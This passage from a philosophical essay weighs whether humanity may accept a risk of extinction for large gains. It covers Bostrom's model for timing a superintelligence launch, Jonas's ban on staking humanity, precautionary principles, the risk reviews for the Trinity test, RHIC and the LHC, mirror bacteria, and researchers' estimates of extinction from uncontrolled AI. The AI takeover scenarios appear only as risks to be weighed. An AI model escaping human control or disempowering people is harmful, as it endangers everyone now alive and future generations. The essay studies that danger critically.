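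The models also differ in what people lose by refusing the gamble. In Growiec and Prettner's model, well-being keeps growing slowly forever if there is no AI takeover, so a planner who refuses keeps nearly everything. In Bostrom's, everyone who refuses will be dead within a few decades. In reality, individuals die while humanity continues, and each model includes only one of these facts.

The economists' planner also doesn't protect later generations very well. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and a coefficient of 1.5, she would accept the certain extinction of humanity in 196 years in exchange for fast growth until then. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, extinction would have to be about 3,600 years away for her to accept it. She is cautious about immediate extinction because she has little use for more wealth, not because she is concerned for people in the year 4000.

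### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom reduces people's interests almost entirely to the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if they believed they could have those years. But overriding their answers on the grounds that they have misjudged their own interests would be paternalistic, and Häggström does not favour a paternalism that would expose them to a 95 per cent risk of death.

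Bostrom thinks the wishes that come from people's concern for one another roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry it for hers. But such wishes can cancel only between relatives who are already alive. Häggström cares about future generations, who have no wishes that could cancel his. People alive today can want humanity to continue, as Scheffler thinks they do, so an analysis of what is good for existing people can include the future.

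In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that governments act much more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the living, and they leave large debts behind. This describes governments fairly, but his critics' argument requires only a modest concern for posterity, and someone can care less about future people while still caring whether there are any.

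Another critic used the model's own arithmetic to argue against it. In the simplest model, only the expected number of deaths matters, so a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to a policy that certainly kills 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find that policy monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about the future has a reason to think the launch is even worse, because the policy leaves about 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

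Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out, and if killing and inequality count, it is hard to see why the end of humanity should not count as well.

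Bostrom has never claimed that the models settle the matter. In the paper, he leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion, he wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that several of his earlier papers focused mostly on the impersonal side. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its scope a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom is responsible for his choice of which half of the question to publish first. Studying one consideration at a time is legitimate, but the first sentence of the abstract claims that superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette, without mentioning this limit on the analysis. The claim is true only if one ignores everybody who has not been born.

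### What the wait costs, and whom

The patient in the analogy risks his own life for his own benefit. If his operation fails, his children survive him, whereas a failed launch would also kill the children and leave no grandchildren. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary reason for treating the two risks differently: a population can replace individuals who die separately, but not if everyone dies at once.

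Applying one example to both groups shows the size of the conflict. Suppose that the danger of a launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Existing people die at Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent a year while they wait. Humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year until the launch, and is permanently safe if the launch succeeds.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Existing people still alive | Their average remaining life, counted from today | Humanity's chance of long-run survival |
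|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 years | 50% |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years | 81% |
| In 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 years | 92% |
| In 38 years | 0.9% | 39% | 561 years | 95% |

Nobody should want to launch now, since waiting 9.4 years is better for both existing people and future generations. Existing people do best with a launch at that point, but humanity's chance of survival is highest with a wait of about 38 years. If the living choose the earlier date, they gain about 350 years each on average, and the chance that there will be no later generations rises from 5 to 19 per cent.

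If people alive today were willing to give up about a tenth of their expected gain for the sake of future generations, they would wait roughly 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. Bostrom's launch dates are therefore best only for people who give future generations no weight, and even slight concern for those generations can double the wait.

A longer wait also does less harm than it seems if one counts people born in the meantime. By the 38th year, most people now alive would be dead, but others would have been born and would receive the long lives instead. On an impersonal view, the world has lost 38 years of better and longer lives, which is little compared with a future of many thousands of years. But a woman who dies in the 37th year loses all the extra life she could have had, and a stranger's living to 1,400 does not compensate her. The best point in favour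 of Bostrom's approach is that waiting harms people who exist now and could say what they are losing.

But every earlier generation also faced death. If ten of them had each taken a 50 per cent risk of extinction for a chance at much longer lives, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all ten gambles. People alive today exist partly because their ancestors had no such gamble to take, and they would hardly think it fair if those ancestors had given their interests no weight.

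The conflict would shrink if people could live longer without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which mortality falls to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. If a dangerous system already exists and its initial risk is 80 per cent, the best pause then grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to nearly 34 if people discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3. Critics complained that Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, though he thinks it has been slow so far. Funding ordinary medical research to slow ageing would give people alive today some of what they hope to get from the gamble, and less reason to hurry at the expense of future generations.

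## Should some stakes never be gambled?

Bostrom's comparison with surgery on a dying patient works only if humanity may take the same kind of risk as a patient. The philosopher Hans Jonas denied this. He thought a sick person might reasonably choose a promising cure that could kill him, but humanity must prefer treatments that merely ease its troubles to any cure that could destroy it. If he was right, nobody may gamble with everyone's survival, however large the expected gain, so there is no best date for such a gamble.

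### Power without foresight

Jonas set out the problem in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a lecture that the journal *Social Research* published the following year. He argued that earlier ethics concerned people who lived at the same time and dealt with one another. The important effects of an act came soon and close by, so ordinary people knew enough to act well, and nobody blamed them for what happened long afterwards. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and are often irreversible. People's power to produce these effects has outgrown their ability to predict them.

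Ekeli treats unforeseeable harm as excusable. But Jonas thinks that people who know they cannot foresee the results of an act have a duty to find out more, and that meanwhile "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint".

Jonas also thought that existing moral theories could not explain why humanity should continue. Kant asked people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws, but someone can consistently will that the living enjoy themselves and that humanity then dies out. So Jonas proposed a new imperative, meant more for public policy than private conduct: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

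Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) argues that when an act could lead to catastrophe on the largest scale, a prediction of a bad outcome should count for more than a prediction of a good one. Jonas compares an untried experiment to a shot at a target, which has one way to hit and endless ways to miss. Evolution can withstand many misses because its steps are small and never put everything at risk at once. Technology advances in a few enormous steps, which leave little time to correct mistakes. It also gathers momentum, so people are free to take the first step but, in his phrase, become slaves in the ones that follow.

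The target comparison is weaker than it looks because having more ways to fail than to succeed doesn't make failure more likely. A skilled archer hits the target far more often than she would by chance. The point about correction is stronger, because even a skilled archer sometimes misses, and she can learn from a miss only if she survives it.

Jonas adds that people have a great deal to lose, unlike a society in utter misery, which might reasonably stake what little it had on a change. Humanity has inherited the capacity to recognise truth, judge values and act freely, and would need it to tell whether a change was an improvement. He answers the charge of pessimism by saying that the real pessimists are those who think so little of what humanity already has that they would risk it for something better.

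### What a person may stake

Every act is partly a gamble, so Jonas asks what a person may stake. People have a right to be careless with their own property and even their own lives, and any duties that count against this limit the right without abolishing it. Strictly speaking, they have no right to stake anything that belongs to others. But human lives are so entangled that nobody could live by that rule, and doing nothing affects other people too. Jonas therefore allows people to risk others' interests as long as they don't do so thoughtlessly, for example by risking something important for a trivial aim.

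Jonas is stricter when the stake is everything another person has, above all her life. Nobody may risk this for his own advantage, or even to save his own life. A political leader may risk the nation's existence, as in some decisions about war, but only to save the nation from a terrible future, not to win it a magnificent one. Jonas argues that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. This rules out the great gambles of technology, because people take them to improve on what they already have.

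Jonas limits even the leader's exception. If the gamble fails, the nation may perish but humanity will still exist, and the leader can presume that the citizens would have agreed to the risk. Nobody can presume that future humanity would agree to its own non-existence. A leader therefore may not use means that could destroy humanity, even to save the nation. Jonas concludes that people must never stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He includes "essence" because people could survive and still lose what made them human. If technology left later generations degraded but content, he would count their lack of complaint as a further charge against those responsible.

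Whether something counts as preventing an evil or gaining an improvement depends on the starting point. Bostrom presents superintelligence as a rescue for people who would otherwise die. Jonas would probably have called centuries of extra life an improvement at most, and he doubted that they would be even that. He argued that a population that abolished death would have to stop having children, and would lose the fresh view of the world that each new generation brings. A dying woman can reply that death is still an evil even if it is normal, and that smallpox was once normal too. But if the stake is humanity, the relevant comparison is with humanity's existing condition, and humanity has always lived with ageing and could continue to do so.

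Jonas bases the ban on a duty that concerns the idea of humanity, which in his view requires that there be people to embody it. Like Finneron-Burns, he holds that those who never exist have no claims on anyone. Because the duty doesn't depend on such claims, the non-identity problem doesn't affect his argument, but he must find another foundation for it. He looks to nature, arguing that living things have purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that those able to protect this good ought to do so. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, finds the central step unclear, and quotes a footnote in which Jonas admits that it exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible answers. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, also thinks that Jonas fails to establish the metaphysics he needs. One could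 defend the ban on other grounds, such as Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, but it is hard to see how they would make the ban absolute.

### Caution under stated conditions

The *precautionary principle* says that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, looks for a narrow version that is hard to reject. He builds it on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Maximin is absurd as a rule for every decision. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and a much better one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago might crash, so maximin implies taking the local job. Gardiner follows John Rawls in restricting the rule to certain conditions, and adds one of his own.

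1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The Chicago job fails the first two conditions, because air crash rates are well known and a better job matters a good deal.

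Only some extinction risks meet the first condition. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from past impacts, so people can weigh that risk in the ordinary way. Nobody has comparable evidence about a technology that has never existed, and Ord's 1 in 6 for this century is a considered judgement, not a measured frequency. Some decision theorists would object that such a judgement is still a probability and that people should use it. Gardiner's condition allows for this, since it also covers people who have figures but good reason to distrust them. Oddly, if scientists established that some technology carried exactly a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the principle would no longer forbid it. This is tolerable only because other moral principles can condemn a known risk of that size.

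How much people care about further gains depends on who they are. People as well off as those in Growiec and Prettner's more cautious cases could forgo extra wealth with little regret. But a woman of 80 who hopes for a cure for ageing could gain more years than she has already lived, and poor people may badly need growth that rich people can do without. The condition also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum. Refusing the gamble doesn't guarantee that if humanity would still face a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century.

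Extinction that kills eight billion people easily meets the third condition, even for someone who gives no weight to the unborn. Extinction through painless infertility is a harder case, because on some views there is little wrong with it. The escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory is surely a realistic risk, since viruses have escaped from laboratories before and natural ones have spread around the world.

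Gardiner's principle therefore forbids taking a poorly understood risk of extinction when the gain is modest and refusing is safe. It covers fewer cases than Jonas's ban and leaves out many of the gambles people dispute, because the promised gain is enormous or refusing is also dangerous.

### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors argue that weighing expected costs against expected benefits fails when ruin is possible. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery.

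Suppose a gambler stakes everything she has on each bet, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling it and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. Each bet raises her expected wealth by 20 per cent, so after ten bets it is about 6.2 times what she started with. But the chance that she still has any money is only 0.6 per cent. The average comes entirely from the case in which she wins every bet and has 1,024 times the original sum. If she staked a small part of her money each time, she could expect to do well for years.

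Taleb and his co-authors distinguish harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a whole system. They leave local harm, such as a car crash, to ordinary risk management. If an action could cause harm that spreads everywhere, they think the people who want to take it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this standard to genetically modified crops, which is the most disputable part of their case because they rely on the general fact that crops spread and interact, without identifying a particular way the crops would ruin humanity.

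The gambler goes broke because she keeps betting, but a one-in-a-million risk taken only once doesn't accumulate. Taleb and his co-authors reply that if one such risk is reasonable, so is the next, and that anyone who accepts them all on this basis will eventually face ruin. This is a good argument against judging each gamble by itself, but it supports a limit on the total, such as Ord's risk budget, at least as well as it supports a ban. Ten risks of one in a million still leave a 99.999 per cent chance of survival. And if some constant background risk remains, even people who never gamble will eventually face ruin.

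### When caution does harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including precaution. A government that bans nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. One that requires years of tests for a new medicine protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

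This objection is powerful against a rule that forbids serious harm of any kind, but a rule that applies only to extinction largely avoids it. Coal smoke kills many people without threatening to kill everyone, so the extinction rule would not forbid burning coal. In most choices, at most one option carries a realistic risk of extinction. Sunstein accepts a narrow "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst dangers when people cannot assign probabilities to them, though he also wants regulators to consider the costs of precaution.

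Narrowing the rule has a drawback. If research on a medicine that could save millions carried a realistic but very small risk of extinction, Jonas's ban would give those millions no weight. Gardiner's second condition would at least require regulators to consider how much people would lose by going without the medicine.

### Which dangers are realistic?

Neil Manson points out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that, with enough imagination, one can connect any precaution to a catastrophe. For example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause economic hardship, which might lead to political turmoil, which might end in nuclear war.

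Jonas is especially open to this objection because he recommends treating a possible catastrophe as certain. If launching a new technology might end humanity and not launching it might too, nobody can act as though both were certain. He limits the advice to serious and well-founded possibilities, but this leaves open how much evidence is enough.

People have proposed several numerical thresholds for deciding whether a danger is realistic, but Gardiner cannot easily adopt one because his principle is for cases in which nobody has reliable probabilities. Still, people can often tell that a danger is realistic without putting a number on it. Biologists can describe how an engineered virus might escape, spread and kill, and can point to past cases of each. In Manson's chain of events, cutting emissions leads to war through hardship and turmoil, but unchecked warming could lead to war in the same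 way. Without evidence that one route is more likely than the other, the possibility of war is not a reason for or against cutting emissions.

Asking for a known mechanism is a sensible test, but unfamiliar dangers can fail it. In 1900, nobody could have described how a nuclear weapon works. Theis explains that Jonas wanted people to look for unknown dangers through well-informed thought experiments and to consult their fears before their wishes, a method he called the "heuristics of fear". The test also rewards those who avoid looking, since a company that never studies how its product might cause a disaster will not discover the mechanism that would prevent its sale. Under the duty to find out, a danger does not count as fanciful merely because those who would profit from the product have failed to investigate it.

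### Extinction on both sides

Applying the rule only to extinction doesn't help when refusing a risk could also end in extinction. On path B, for example, people accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction to make later centuries far safer. Maximin gives no reason to prefer either taking this step or refusing it, because the worst outcome is extinction either way.

Jonas's ban seems to forbid the step. But he counts doing nothing as a kind of action, so he cannot say that those who refuse the step are staking nothing. His exception for averting a great evil doesn't clearly apply, since he defends it on the assumption that humanity will survive if the gamble fails.

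One could keep the ban by rejecting his view of inaction and holding that people have a duty not to create a danger of extinction, even to remove a larger one. This gives a clear answer, but it would leave humanity much less likely to survive in the long run, and the inherited danger could kill people just as a failed gamble could.

A more plausible reply is to compare the total risk of extinction under each option, choose the option with the lowest total, and consider other benefits only when the totals are equal. This fits Jonas's remark that it can be right to risk everything to save what one cannot do without. But this reply replaces the ban with a ranking, which requires probabilities that people often don't have. When they don't, his preference for modest treatments over a radical cure makes good sense. A small, reversible step that reduces the danger a little also gives people time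 to learn, as they do on path C.

### A ban or a very large cost?

Giving extinction infinite negative value would be a poor way to express the ban, because every option with any chance of extinction would then have the same infinitely negative expected value, and a 50 per cent risk would be no worse than a risk of one in a billion. Ranking options by their total risk of extinction avoids this problem, but reducing that risk by one part in 10^20 would then take priority over saving a million people from malaria. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, that reduction saves only a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation. A ban on creating new risks does not have this consequence, because it leaves people free to spend their money on malaria.

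An absolute ban on risking extinction usually leads to the same decision as weighing the expected harm against the benefits. Both rule out a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for slightly cheaper electricity. But the expected harm is smaller if humanity will probably die out soon anyway, or if future lives will be bad, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. None of this matters to Jonas, who thinks that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always exceeds happiness. Many people will find that claim too strong, but a ban does stop one generation from excusing its own recklessness on the grounds that others will probably be reckless too.

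| Gamble | Very high expected cost | Jonas's ban | Gardiner's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known 10% risk of extinction, for a future twice as valuable | Allows it, since 0.9 × 2 is more than 1 | Forbids it | Doesn't apply, because the probability is known |
| A known one-in-a-trillion risk, to save a million lives | Allows it, since the expected loss is 10,000 lives even on Bostrom's figure | Forbids it if the danger is well founded | Doesn't apply, because the probability is known |
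| A realistic risk of unknown size, for slightly cheaper goods | Depends on a guess at the probability | Forbids it | Forbids it if people would be safe without it |
| A 10% risk now that removes a larger risk later | Allows it | Gives no clear answer | Gives no answer, because the worst outcomes are equal |

The ban is most attractive in the first case, because the people who promise a future twice as valuable are often the ones who want to take the gamble, and a firm rule protects everyone else from their optimism. The ban is hardest to defend in the second case, where following it would mean letting a million people die to avoid a risk smaller than many that people already take.

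A more moderate rule would forbid staking humanity to gain an improvement, but would require comparing total risks when the alternative is also dangerous. It would still forbid the first gamble and could allow the last. To allow the second, it would also need to set an acceptable level of risk.

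## What odds have been accepted when everyone was at stake?

People who have to approve an experiment can't leave the acceptable level of risk open, as philosophers can. Several times since 1945, scientists have had to decide whether to go ahead with something that, on some theory, might kill everyone. They sometimes named a limit on the risk, but more often they argued that the risk was too small to need one.

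### The Trinity test

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

Three of the project's physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, wrote up the calculation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Even so, the air lost energy by radiation faster than it gained energy by fusion at every temperature they considered. They were worried that at extremely high temperatures, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But to reach such temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more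 than 50 metres in radius. On their figures, that would take over a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity device contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, which made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström cites this sentence as evidence that those in charge went ahead without being certain. However, the report dates from 1946, after the test (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). It summarises earlier calculations, but was also written with the much larger hydrogen bombs that might follow in mind.

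The report gives no probability. The number usually quoted comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, through an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent writes that he cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

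Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the three-in-a-million limit, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to risk human extinction. If so, his limit corresponded to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. But in the same story, Compton reportedly said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out any risk, even one of three in a million.

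The project was secret, so nobody could ask the people exposed to the risk. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, and their argument was much better than Compton's number suggests. But the number is poor evidence of what odds people have accepted, because it describes a limit one man may have had in mind rather than a measured risk.

### Heavy ions at Brookhaven

In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Most of the worry about the collider concerned *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract a nucleus, absorb it, and keep absorbing more until it had consumed the Earth.

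Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to assess the danger, and they finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a disaster required four separate things to be true, each of which experts considered unlikely. They also argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying it.

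In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), a team at the European laboratory CERN, looked for a bound that relied less on theory. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might break up before it could do harm, but one made at RHIC could be almost at rest. The team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. The team concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

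Their own figures don't support this. They imply a risk of at most two in a billion per year, so the expected number of killer strangelets over 500 million years could be as high as one, in which case the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. Kent points out that the bound shows only that the Earth would be unlikely to be destroyed early in such a run.

He found a similar mistake in the first version of the Brookhaven report, which said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". He suggests that the physicists may have misread the evidence from the Moon's survival. If RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on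 the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore excellent evidence against a high risk, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

After Kent's criticism, the physicists removed the reassuring phrases. The revised version gives bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years that range from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues decline to say what level would be acceptable. They rely on the theoretical arguments, which they consider compelling on their own.

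Kent converts the bounds into expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The weakest revised bound allows up to 60,000, and the main bound from Dar and colleagues allows up to 120. He doubts that the government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent has the stronger argument about the bounds, since an upper bound is reassuring only if one would accept a risk that large. But the bounds are not estimates of the risk, and Kent agrees that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct.

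He also objects to how the decision was made. As he understands it, the American government authorised the experiments partly because of the original report, and Brookhaven did not try to get approval again after the report was revised. Physicists and administrators had decided what counted as safe without involving risk specialists or representatives of the public.

### Black holes at CERN

A different worry arose around 2001, when some physicists suggested that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might produce microscopic black holes if space had extra dimensions. Eric Johnson's legal history *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces CERN's replies. In 2003, a panel reported that the black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether real black holes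 evaporate. CERN then formed a new group of five, most of whom worked in its own theory division.

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the new group, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. This is not enough to show that black holes would be safe, for the same reason as with strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole, and found eight suitable white dwarfs. If cosmic rays produced dangerous black holes, these stars should have been destroyed long ago.

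Johnson shows how the conclusion that the collider was safe was stated more strongly at each stage of CERN's review. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, which included Mangano, found "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger. The public saw the papers only after the committee had approved them. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga proposed raising the collider's energy in small steps, but by then the collider was only a few weeks from starting.

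None of these documents gives a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one of less than 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford.

The LHC has run for years without incident, which rules out some of the feared disasters but not all. The chemist and chaos theorist Otto Rössler had calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. In one case Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to do so. The argument for safety still depends mainly on the physics and on the survival of white dwarfs.

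### When the safety argument may be wrong

A figure such as 10^−40 assumes that the argument behind it contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only the first of these four quantities. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first half of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second half is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. If the reported risk were 10^−40 instead, the total would still be one in a million.

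A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model implying that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Long arguments are especially prone to error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

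Nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos made such a mistake with the Castle Bravo test in 1954. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The case for RHIC's safety also had a flaw, which the experts had missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Observers would always find that their own planet had survived, even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

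When the formula is applied to the LHC, the result depends mostly on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it would be bold to assume the chance is that low without a substantial argument, and they want more analysis by a group that includes people from outside physics.

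A physicist could object that 0.15 per cent is still very high, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. Dangerous black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate, and grow in a way that spared the white dwarfs. The objection is fair, so the formula does not establish that colliders carry a one-in-a-million risk, though it does show that nobody should take 10^−40 literally.

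Additional arguments can reduce the risk of error if they are independent. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, since their argument from white dwarfs is needed only if black holes fail to evaporate. But the arguments are not fully independent, because a serious mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

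This reasoning doesn't forbid a harmless act such as dropping a pencil because, as with crossing a street, not doing it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own paper may be mistaken. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million.

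### Mirror bacteria

Biologists considering mirror bacteria have so far chosen not to take the risk. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form for their proteins and the same form for their DNA. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria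 probably could not infect them either. If mirror bacteria could live on nutrients found outdoors, they might spread across the world, and nobody could recall them. The scientists thought building one was probably at least a decade away.

They gave no probability of extinction and did not need one. Some of them, including Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells themselves, so they were giving up their own research. The sacrifice is fairly small, because chemists can already make many individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. The case nearly meets Gardiner's conditions for extreme caution, because the probabilities are unknown, the further gains are modest, and refusing to make the cells seems safe.

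The warning could also be mistaken, since mirror bacteria might find too little food outside a laboratory, or immune systems might cope with them better than expected. In that case, heeding the warning would mean losing only some research, whereas the harm from wrongly assuming safety could be irreversible. Researchers met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss the next steps. Much of the disagreement has been about where to stop, for example whether anyone should build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for producing drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

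### Advanced AI

People discussing AI have named much higher odds. In February 2023, during a year working at OpenAI, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Some readers took this as Aaronson's estimate of the risk from AI. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he denied having given an estimate, then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity" at around 2 per cent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and concluded that research should go on "with extreme caution".

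His limit and his estimate are therefore the same number, but they measure different things. The limit is the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, while his case for continuing AI research depends on the hope that AI will also prevent catastrophes. That hope supports the research only if there is no safer way to prevent them. Aaronson was stating a personal view in a blog post, not setting policy, but he was unusually frank in naming a figure.

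An episode of the SSC Podcast (2023) that March listed estimates ranging from Aaronson's 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The figure for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was 10 to 20 per cent. Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' median estimate for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI.

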